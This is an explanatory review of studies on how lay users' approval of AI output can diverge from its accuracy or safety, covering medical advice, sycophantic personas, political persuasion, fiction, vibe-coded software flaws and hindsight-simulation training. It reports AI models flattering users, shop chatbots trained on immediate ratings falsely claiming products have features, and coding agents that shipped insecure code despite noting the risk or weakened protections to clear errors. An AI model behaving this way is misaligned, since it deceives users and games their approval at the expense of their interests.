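Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid, almost the same share as for the high-accuracy ones. Approval from such a reader is therefore weak evidence that an answer is accurate. Of the original 150 AI answers, 56% were high-accuracy. If a reader approved them at the rates in the table, 58% of the answers she approved would be high-accuracy, an increase of two percentage points.

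Clarity is the surface feature most likely to explain these ratings. Participants said they understood the AI's answers better, and some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors. Length does not explain the ratings, since the three groups of answers had similar word counts. Clarity is valuable in medical advice, but here the less accurate answers were nearly as clear as the more accurate ones.

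The false approval rate of 87% is uncertain, partly because "low accuracy" included answers that one physician had accepted and the other three had marked "maybe", so not all of them were wrong. The physicians who set these labels also appear to have known that they were judging AI output, which may have made some labels too harsh. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while a separate group who did not know found no significant difference. The public was therefore not necessarily wrong to rate the AI above the doctors. Stronger evidence of a problem is that the public's ratings fell only a little when the AI's answers got worse.

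Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found a similar preference in law. They showed people in the UK advice on planning, property and traffic problems and asked how willing they would be to act on it. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, and a second experiment produced the same result. In one case, a neighbour who has been refused planning permission seems about to demolish his own house. The lawyer and the model cite different sections of the same Act. A reader without legal training cannot tell from the text which section fits the case, and can only compare how the advice is written. However, the experiments measured willingness to act, and preferring the model's advice is a mistake only where that advice is worse.

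Recognising AI text does not seem to solve the problem. Knowing that a machine wrote an answer may be a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time and still overlooked many of its errors. In a third experiment, Schneiders and colleagues found that people could tell the model's advice from the lawyer's at rates above chance. The readers of the medical answers, however, could not identify the source, with success rates of 50 to 53%.

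*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small study with newer models, suggests that non-specialist reviewers can also miss real improvements. The researchers asked six models to plan a cancer study, with and without a package of instructions and analysis tools from their own company. Reviewers with some biomedical knowledge but no specialist expertise rated Kimi K2.6's plans 1.68 points higher on a seven-point scale when it had the package, while the experts saw no improvement. The experts saw a large gain for GPT-5.4 (1.25 points), which the other reviewers barely noticed (0.23). These figures rest on three or four outputs per model. The two experts also differed from each other by more than the package's average benefit, so expert judgement can be noisy too.

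### Agreement as a cue

A reader who cannot assess an answer can still compare it with what she already believes. This makes agreement a surface feature, which favours sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how users rate assistants that differ in sycophancy. They created four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its standing instructions. The "objective" persona had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered evidence or a good argument. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was supportive and criticised only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The "baseline" persona received no special instructions.

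The researchers first ran the personas on existing tests. One had general knowledge questions with no hint of what the user thought. In another, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The researchers then ran two studies with people. In one, 200 participants discussed policy questions with a persona. In the other, 198 different participants used a persona's feedback to improve their writing.

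| Persona | Accuracy, neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which confidence fell | Average gain in writing score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The personas did almost equally well on neutral questions, so the instructions seem to have changed how readily the model deferred to users rather than how well it could answer. Users least liked the objective persona, which deferred less readily. In policy discussions on content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, participants gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also rated it as less respectful than each of the others and less trustworthy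 than the baseline.

The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline, possibly because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. On one two-choice test, where a neutral model would side with the user half the time, the baseline did so 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective persona. When users said they really liked a piece of their own work, the baseline's feedback was more positive in 95% of the cases where there was a difference. A user who praises a draft and then asks the model for a second opinion is therefore likely to get more praise.

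The gap in the paper's title combines results from two different tasks. The accuracy figures come from automated tests, while the satisfaction ratings come from conversations about questions with no agreed right answer, so no participant chose a wrong answer over a correct one. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot say which change users disliked. If it was the tone, a more tactful assistant might keep its accuracy without losing approval. The study does establish that a developer who chose among these four personas by user satisfaction would have rejected the one that best kept to its correct answers.

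It is unclear from the writing study whether users lose anything by preferring an agreeable assistant. Participants wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then asked their persona for feedback at least twice and revised. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

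Candid feedback may still be better than flattery. Feedback of all kinds improved the emails by an average of only 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the objective persona and the baseline runs from −0.13 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with an advantage more than half as large as that improvement, or with a small disadvantage. Complaining about headphones is also not very hard, and a task in which the writer had more to get wrong would have been a better test of whether criticism helps.

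The grading also weakens the null result. GPT-5.6-Sol scored the emails against the marking scheme of an English-language examination, and the researchers did not validate its scores with human raters. An AI grader may respond to fluency and completeness as people do. If so, it would give similar marks to two polished emails even if only one was likely to get the customer a refund. The study is therefore good evidence that the objective persona lost approval, but weak evidence that users would have gained nothing from it. The paper cites studies of personal advice and debugging that found clearer harm from sycophancy.

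### Persuasion and accuracy

Text can also win agreement by piling up facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight approaches, including telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence.

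Models instructed to supply facts were the most persuasive. They moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, against 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to supply facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Comparing the approaches, the researchers estimated that each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

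A language model and professional fact-checkers then assessed 466,769 of the claims. Changes to instructions or training that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Readers can notice that an argument contains many facts, but most can't tell whether those facts are true, and a participant could hardly check 25 of them in nine minutes.

One training method is much like picking the best-looking of several drafts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This made open-source models about 2.3 points more persuasive and increased the number of factual claims they made.

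The result does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 facts in favour of an assigned position may run out of true ones and add false ones to reach the number. Changing someone's political opinion is also different from getting them to approve a draft, and most assistants are not instructed to persuade. But the same pressure exists wherever a model gains from seeming well informed to people who can't check. The effects can also last, since between 36 and 42% of the shift in opinion produced by GPT-4o remained a month later. Models may now be more persuasive than skilled people, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) states, but this does not require them to be right more often.

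### When the lay reader is not wrong

In all these cases, the text could be wrong, or at least give better or worse advice. Fiction is different because if an untrained reader enjoys a story that a novelist finds clumsy, the novelist can't point to a fact about the story that proves the reader wrong.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how trained writers and general readers judge human and AI writing. Trained writers, most from leading American creative writing programmes, and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The judges were 28 trained writers, none of whom assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They read the passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the better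 written one and the one closer to the author's style.

When the models were given only instructions and some examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, but general readers chose the AI passage for quality in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a related study by two of the same researchers, examined the reasons readers gave. Lay readers mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

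The lay readers' reasons closely resemble those of the programmers who overlooked ChatGPT's errors. The programmers, however, were using readability as evidence that an answer was correct, while a reader who wants an easy story and chooses one has judged the quality she cares about. The lay readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, which Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected because tastes vary. The low agreement could also mean that many of them chose more or less at random, though random choices would not produce a consistent lean towards the AI.

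The experts' preference changed after the researchers trained ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, which removed many of its clichés. Lay readers then chose the AI passage for quality about 70% of the time, and the trained writers about 58%. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told writers that they had preferred AI passages, many doubted their own judgement of good writing. Anyone who had treated the experts' first verdict as correct and the lay readers' as a mistake would have to explain why the experts later moved towards the lay readers' view.

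Even in fiction, a reader may not know enough to answer some questions. Someone who has not read Han Kang, for example, can only guess whether a passage resembles her prose. On this question, general readers showed no overall preference between the human and the prompted AI passages, while the trained readers clearly favoured the human ones.

How well a user can judge a draft also depends on whose taste it has to satisfy. A person who asks for a bedtime story for her own child can approve it with complete authority. If she plans to submit a story to a literary magazine, the editors' reaction is hidden from her, and her own enjoyment is only indirect evidence of it. The physiotherapist's confirmation email is in between. She wants it to sound warm to her patients, and since she talks to them every day, her own reaction is probably a fair guide to theirs.

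## How faulty code wins approval

Unlike medical or legal advice, code can be run, which ought to help the user judge it. Without reading any code, the physiotherapist can report a page that crashes, a button that does nothing or a confirmation email that never arrives. When nothing goes wrong, she concludes that the site works. But she has tested only the actions she thought of, which are mostly things honest patients would do.

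### What a trial run leaves out

On the booking site, this JavaScript is enough to display a patient's record:

```
app.get('/records/:id', async (req, res) => {
  const record = await db.findRecord(req.params.id)
  res.render('record', { record })
})
```

The first line applies whenever a browser asks for an address such as /records/1041. The second fetches the record with that number from the database, and the third sends it back as a page. Nothing here checks who is asking. A safer version needs a few more lines:

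```
app.get('/records/:id', async (req, res) => {
  const user = req.session.user
  if (!user) return res.redirect('/login')
  const record = await db.findRecord(req.params.id)
  const allowed = record && (user.isTherapist || record.patientId === user.id)
  if (!allowed) return res.sendStatus(404)
  res.render('record', { record })
})
```

This version sends logged-out visitors to the login page. It shows the record only to the therapist or to the patient it concerns, and returns "not found" to any other logged-in user.

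| Request | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist opens record 1041 | Record | Record |
| Patient 1041 opens record 1041 | Record | Record |
| Patient 1041 asks for record 1042 | Another patient's notes | "Not found" |
| A stranger asks for record 1042 | A patient's notes | Login page |

The physiotherapist tests only requests like those in the first two rows. She clicks on a name and sees the right notes, and perhaps she creates a test patient and opens that page too. Both versions pass these tests. An attacker sends requests like those in the last two rows, using a short script that requests records 1 to 5,000 in turn and saves every page returned. The site handles these requests as ordinary visits, so no error message alerts the owner.

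If the practice has 400 patients, each with an account, there are 160,000 combinations of patient and record, and the site should refuse all but 400 of them. An owner who checks that ten patients can open their own records has tested none of the 159,600 combinations the site should refuse. Patients have no reason to request each other's records either, but attackers look for requests that ordinary users don't make.

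A partial repair can be more misleading than none. If the agent adds only the line that requires users to log in, strangers can't get in, but every patient can still read every other patient's notes. The physiotherapist now sees a login page and reasonably concludes that the site controls who can read each patient's notes.

Flaws of this kind occur in real medical software. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe a healthcare provider's live, vibe-coded platform that exposed a large volume of customer information because it did not control access properly. They also cite a 2025 official vulnerability record on sites built with Lovable, a platform that turns descriptions into applications. Those sites' databases had inadequate rules on which rows each visitor could read, so people without an account could access users' data.

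### Two experiments that seem to disagree

The two best-known controlled experiments on AI assistance and code security date from 2022 and tested people who could program. Both used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students or professionals. All could search the web, and 33 chosen at random could also ask Codex for code. The researchers rated each answer for correctness and security, leaving out one vaguely worded task.

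| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in C | No large difference | No large difference |

In the database task, the unsafe answers inserted the person's name directly into a database command. This works for "Anna", but someone who types a name containing a quotation mark and further commands can make the database run them. The safe method sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as an instruction. Of the participants with AI, 36% wrote the vulnerable version, compared with 7% (one person) of those without it.

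Codex's first draft for one participant in the folder task would open any file, so the participant rightly added an instruction not to open files outside a folder called /safedir. The revised function appeared to comply, since it checked that the requested path began with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. But ".." in a path means "go up one folder", so a path like "/safedir/../private" passes this check but leads outside the folder.

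Another participant tested the draft before approving it. The code for signing messages at first failed to run because a line was missing. The participant used the error message to fix this, wrote some tests, which passed, and submitted an insecure answer. The most common fault in this task was an unsafe source of random numbers. Signatures made this way look and behave like safe ones, so testing whether signing works will not reveal the fault.

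On every task, participants with AI rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among those with AI, the people who trusted it most gave the least secure answers. In the folder task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the AI to produce secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers, though only about four people gave secure answers. Security experience seems to have made participants warier. In the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the AI's outputs into their work, compared with 25% for those without it.

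Perry and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the AI group wrote significantly less secure code. The groups differed clearly on several mistakes, but when the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the overall difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The control group was also small, with 14 people, so 43% of it is only six people.

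Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found in *Lost at C* that a coding assistant added little risk. They gave 58 students two weeks to complete a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves and easily make dangerous mistakes. Half had the assistant, which suggested the next few lines as they typed. All the students had to write the same 11 functions (small, separate pieces of the program) and could run the same basic tests. Three of the researchers then read all the code together without knowing which group had written it.

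On average, the assisted students' code had fewer severe weaknesses per line than the control group's. Sandoval and colleagues tested the more cautious claim that the assisted rate was at most 10% higher. The support for this claim was statistically significant (p = 0.04) for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a working program, but not quite significant (p = 0.06) for those that also passed the tests.

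However, the assisted students wrote more code and finished more functions. They averaged 2.21 severe weaknesses per function, against 2.09 in the control group, and had 451 in total, against 290. The rate is the right measure for a company that will get the program written either way. But without AI, someone like the physiotherapist would have no program, and so none of its flaws.

A user who approved only the functions that passed the basic tests would not have got safer ones. Across both groups, functions that passed had an average of 2.2 severe weaknesses, and functions that compiled but failed had 2.1. The audit was strict and counted every missing check for an empty value, though some of those omissions might never cause harm. One student accepted a suggested function that turned a list item into text. It passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would have overrun the memory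 set aside for it.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Four of the five tasks in Perry and colleagues' experiment had a tempting unsafe shortcut. Participants could find the safe method by searching the web, but people with an assistant may search less. The fifth task was in C, like the shopping list, and also showed no large difference. People make plenty of mistakes in C without help. In the shopping-list experiment, the assisted students typed 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws.

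The tools and time limits also differed. Perry and colleagues' participants got whole answers from Codex and could submit them within minutes, while the students got short suggestions to fit into a program they were already writing. The findings are therefore compatible. An assistant can do harm when it gives users a finished answer they would otherwise have had to look up, and can make little difference when they would write error-prone code anyway.

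More recent work suggests that people who code without AI can also be overconfident. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment with two tasks, one on encrypted connections in Java and one on OAuth, a standard for letting one service use a person's account on another. The researchers told participants that their code would be assessed for security. Nobody produced a fully secure solution, with or without AI, yet most participants were confident in their solutions. On the first task, only three people without AI and one with it acknowledged that their code was insecure.

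*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, combined interviews with observed coding sessions. It found that assistants produced plausible code with incomplete security unless the engineer explicitly told them to do otherwise. Engineers know what directions to give, but none of these four studies tested people who could not program.

### What vibe coders say about checking

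Evidence about people who build software without reading the code comes mostly from their own accounts. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) extracted 518 descriptions of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Of these descriptions, 132 concerned checking the code. In 36% of them, the user skipped testing and review. In 29%, somebody tested or edited the code by hand, in 18% the user simply trusted it, and in 10% the user left the checking to the AI.

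These percentages are shares of descriptions, so one blogger can count several times. The selection also favours careless users, because the researchers looked for signs of vibe coding, such as minimal testing, and excluded accounts by experienced developers who had checked everything properly. The review shows how people skip checking, but the 36% does not estimate how many people do so.

The same three researchers then surveyed 162 vibe coders for *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), recruiting 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals through an online research platform. All three groups gave similar answers about the code: they tended to agree or stay neutral when asked whether it was fragile and whether it could look correct while hiding deeper problems. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. Non-developers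 were the only group in which anyone said they never checked it.

Non-developers and professionals differed most clearly once something had visibly gone wrong. Non-developers were more likely to ask the AI again instead of tracking down the error themselves, and to give up because they could not understand the code. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they ran code without checking it first, reviewed it carefully, or trusted code they did not fully understand.

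"Checking" code can mean very different things. The physiotherapist could truthfully say that she always checks, because she clicks through every new version, while a professional who says the same may have read the part of the code that decides who sees a record. In all three groups, the typical respondent agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works.

When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, the group people had put themselves in no longer predicted how often they checked. People who did more coding without AI checked more often. This suggests that practice matters more than the label, though expertise is still relevant, since nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI. The labels were also unstable, as 25 of the 96 participants whom the researchers could match to an earlier screening had put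 themselves in a different group four weeks before.

People may describe themselves in a survey as more careful than they are. A survey also can't show whether a check would have found anything. Somebody has to examine the software to find that out.

### What auditors found in live applications

Deng and colleagues looked for flaws that AI had introduced in 200 live web applications. They started with 9,041 open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that showed traces of Claude Code or Lovable and in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications running online, and the researchers picked 200 at random. AI agents audited each one four times. After removing duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. An AI check and an independent review by two of the researchers confirmed 1,186 of them.

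Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high severity. The most common kind was faulty access control, which includes the open patient records. It accounted for 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications, and about three-quarters of these were in code that runs on the server, which visitors never see.

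Deng and colleagues also read the code, its comments and its change history to work out how each flaw arose. More than half of the flaws (658) broke what the researchers call hidden security rules, which are necessary for safety but which nobody had stated. One such rule is "Only the patient and the therapist may open this record." Breaking a hidden rule often doesn't affect visible functions, so nothing prompts the user to state it later.

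Another 174 flaws came from designing for a demonstration. In one application, a step labelled "encrypt" only rewrote users' access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, in a form anyone can reverse before they were stored. In 110 cases, the agent had added a protection in one place but not everywhere it was needed. For instance, a new part of one application checked for a key, but 11 older functions remained open to anyone. In 100 others, the agent had removed a visible error by weakening a protection, so a complaint about a broken feature could lead it to introduce a flaw.

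The audit found vulnerabilities, but it did not establish that anyone had exploited them. Nor does it show that AI writes less secure applications than people do, because the researchers did not audit comparable applications written by hand. Open-source projects may also differ from commercial ones, and it is unclear how many of the builders could program.

Figures from different scans are hard to compare. RedAccess found sensitive corporate information in about 1.3% of the apps and other assets it counted. That doesn't contradict the 91%, because RedAccess looked for exposed data, while Deng and colleagues read the code for any exploitable flaw.

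Raw counts from automatic tools are less reliable still. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (a different paper with the same main title), ran one scanner on seven of their own early prototypes and reported 970 security issues. Each prototype had at most 6,000 lines, so that is at least 23 issues per thousand lines. Deng and colleagues confirmed 0.41 per thousand. Early prototypes may well be worse than live applications, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from what each team counted. Deng and colleagues discarded 44% of their distinct candidates after checking them. Waseem and colleagues' severity counts also add up to only 914, which leaves 56 issues unexplained.

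### Which flaws a user could have found

Deng and colleagues sorted the flaws by cause, not by who could have found them, so nobody knows how many a lay user could have found. Individual cases from the audit and the experiments show how much a lay user's ability to find flaws varies.

| Flaw | What would reveal it | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The login accepts any password | Typing a wrong password | Any user who tries it |
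| Names go straight into a database command | Entering "O'Brien", which causes an error | Any user, by luck |
| Anyone can open any record | Changing the number in the address | Any user who has heard of the problem |
| Eleven functions do not ask for a key | Sending requests without using the site's pages | A developer or a scanner |
| "Encrypted" tokens are easy to reverse | Looking at the stored data or the code | A developer |
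| Signatures use unsafe random numbers | Knowing the weaknesses of the code library | A specialist or a suitable tool |

The login flaw was in one of the audited applications, whose sign-in function looked up the email address and let the visitor in without checking the password. The owner could have discovered this in seconds, but people testing their own site type their own password. Finding the flaw takes no expertise, but the tester has to think of trying something the site should refuse, such as a wrong password.

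In the O'Brien case, the apostrophe ends the name too early, and the database rejects the garbled command. The physiotherapist would probably report that the site has trouble with some Irish names, but a developer would recognise from the same error that visitors can send commands to the database.

Clicking around the site for longer does little to reveal the last three faults. The site's own pages may send the right key even where the server doesn't require one, and a reversible token logs the user in just as a safe one does. She needs a tool or another person to find these faults, and a later section covers how those can help.

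### What a better request can do

The user might also try to prevent the flaws with a better request. Deng and colleagues tested this by recreating 70 situations in which an agent had introduced a vulnerability. They restored each project to its earlier state, asked an agent for the same feature again and checked whether the flaw came back. In the basic set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra received a short request of the kind a non-expert would write. Seven variations each changed one thing. Each situation was run three times in each of the eight set-ups, for 1,680 runs in all.

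| Change to the basic set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Give the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use a stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Use a weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Write a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

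Asking for production-ready code takes no expertise, and it cut the rate by more than half. It worked particularly well on the unstated rules, where the rate fell from 24% to 6%. A user can therefore name the standard she wants, leave the details to the agent, and improve a quality she can't judge.

The detailed technical request did worst. Deng and colleagues observed that it led the agent to follow the specification more literally, leaving less room for its own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they do not fully understand. The physiotherapist might supply such details if she copied an impressive-looking prompt from a website.

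An 11% risk per flaw is still considerable, because a site has many places where flaws can occur. If it has ten such places and they are independent, the agent gets all ten right about 5% of the time at a 25.7% risk each, and about 31% of the time at 11%. An agent had already failed once in each of the 70 situations, so the rates for ordinary features may be lower. But the user can't tell whether the code she received is flawed. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, the three identical runs did not all give the same result.

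The agent sometimes knew about the risk. The flaw came back in 434 runs, and in 90 of them (21%) the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record of its work. It delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. The researchers found no such acknowledgement in the other 344 runs, but the model might still have identified the problem if asked.

Where the agent puts a warning also matters. The physiotherapist may notice one in the chat, but she will never see one left as a comment in the code. The application that let people in without checking their password contained a comment reminding the developer to add the check later.

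## Consequences that appear after the draft is approved

Some of the results a user cares about come only after she approves a draft. Suppose the physiotherapist asks an AI system for a plan to reduce missed appointments. The draft recommends charging £20 for each one and predicts that this will halve the number. She approves the plan and announces the fee. Whether the plan was good depends on how her patients react over the next few months. An experienced practice manager could predict their reaction better than she can, but not with certainty.

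### Approval as a forecast

When she approves the plan, she expects it to turn out well, largely because of the draft. If the draft had mentioned that some patients might quietly move to another practice, she might have rejected the plan, even though the fee and its effects would have been the same. An assistant can therefore gain her approval either by finding a better plan or by making her more hopeful about the plan it has.

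Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this problem with two averages. Let s be the state of the world, including facts the user does not know, and let z be her state of mind after reading the draft. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect, judged by her own preferences, if the world is in state s and she acts on what she now thinks. The foresight value averages this over her own beliefs, b(s | z). The hindsight value averages it over P(s), the predictions of a "world model", which simulates what will happen without seeing the draft:

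foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

In both formulas, the draft influences her actions through EU(s, z). It also influences how likely the good outcomes seem, but only in the first formula.

Suppose the fee is worth 2 to her if patients accept it and −3 if they leave. After reading the optimistic draft, she thinks there is a 90% chance they will accept it, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. If the real chance is 50%, the hindsight value is −0.5. A draft that gave the real chance would have led her to drop the idea, for a value of 0. She would rate the optimistic draft highly and end up worse off for following it.

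The user can read and understand every word of the plan and still misjudge its consequences. This differs from Lang and colleagues' examples, in which the evaluator misjudged what the AI had done because she saw only a log.

### A shop that hides the product details

Liang and colleagues simulated an online shop to test whether training exploits such forecasts. A customer chooses among three versions of a product and needs one particular feature. In some variants of the task, she also wants the lowest price. The shop's chatbot has a list of eight features for each version, some of them unspecified, but the customer has to ask about them. She then buys one of the three or nothing.

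A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the essential feature scores −1. Otherwise, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but the chatbot's list doesn't give its resolution. The chatbot, which was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, tells her that B has 8K, and she buys it. If B lacks 8K, she scores −1. She would have scored 1,438/1,438 = 1 with C and 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 with A. But when the conversation ends, B looks like the best purchase because she believes it has 8K and costs $428 less than C.

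The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater. It compared conversations in two shops and picked the more satisfactory one. The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B after one common training method, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

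| When the rater gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only customers who bought an unsuitable product score below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought one. Their satisfaction was still close to the maximum. The rating instructions reserved the top mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but the simulated customers had no way to tell whether the information was accurate. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

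### Rating after a simulated outcome

The second and third rows of the table show the effect of the remedy that Liang and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the customer makes her decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. The customer who bought television B would learn about its resolution before rating the conversation. A false promise then does not improve the chatbot's rating, because the simulated outcome depends on what she bought and not on what the chatbot told her. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot cannot make them more favourable by sounding optimistic, which is why even the small model's less accurate simulations helped.

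Even after the improvement, customers were only a little better off than if they had bought nothing. A score of 1 means always buying the cheapest suitable product, though the average cannot reach 1 if some shops have no suitable product.

Part of the shortfall may come from what the rater learns. In the main version of the method, the customer finds out only about the product she bought, so the outcome can expose a false claim about that product without revealing that another was better. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only A had them. She bought A, and its racks were adjustable. The purchase scores 770/950 = 0.81, but she would not learn from its outcome that she had overpaid by $180.

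The later the consequences arrive, the further ahead the rater must look. Suppose the user's monthly reward lies between 0 and 1, and each month counts for γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N months ahead, her estimate of the difference between two options is off by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the total reward can be at most 10, and the error can be at most about 2.5 after 12 months and 0.2 after 36. A physiotherapist who judged the fee after one year could still be quite wrong about it if patients left slowly. The proof also assumes that she can tell how well things are going from what she observes in those months, which she can't do for credence qualities such as the open records.

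Liang and colleagues also tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
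|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings. For the hindsight-trained chatbot, these ratings correlated with how well people's purchases turned out, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. How informative a user's approval is therefore depends on the assistant as well as on the user's ability to judge.

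The experiment made learning from the outcome unusually easy. The researchers told buyers whether they had chosen well, and the purchases were imaginary. The models are also small and now old, and the training relied on simulated raters. A separate check covered only ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and the majority agreed with the simulated rater every time.

A harder problem is that the simulator has to predict the outcome that matters. In the shop, this outcome was whether a product had a particular feature, and the researchers had generated the features themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture a longer chain of causes. For the booking site, the simulation would have to include two patients choosing the same slot at once, or a stranger changing the number in the web address. If it included only honest patients booking one at a time, the physiotherapist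 would see a month of successful appointments and approve the site with more confidence than before.

### Ratings before and after people act

Real users' ratings are harder to compare with outcomes, because most consequences occur outside the chat. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these consequences in conversations with Claude. They divide what they call "disempowerment potential" into three kinds: a conversation may lead a user to false beliefs, the user may hand moral judgements to the AI, or she may let it make or carry out decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a former partner.

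Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

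The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had occurred. The share of thumbs up fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own, but it stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

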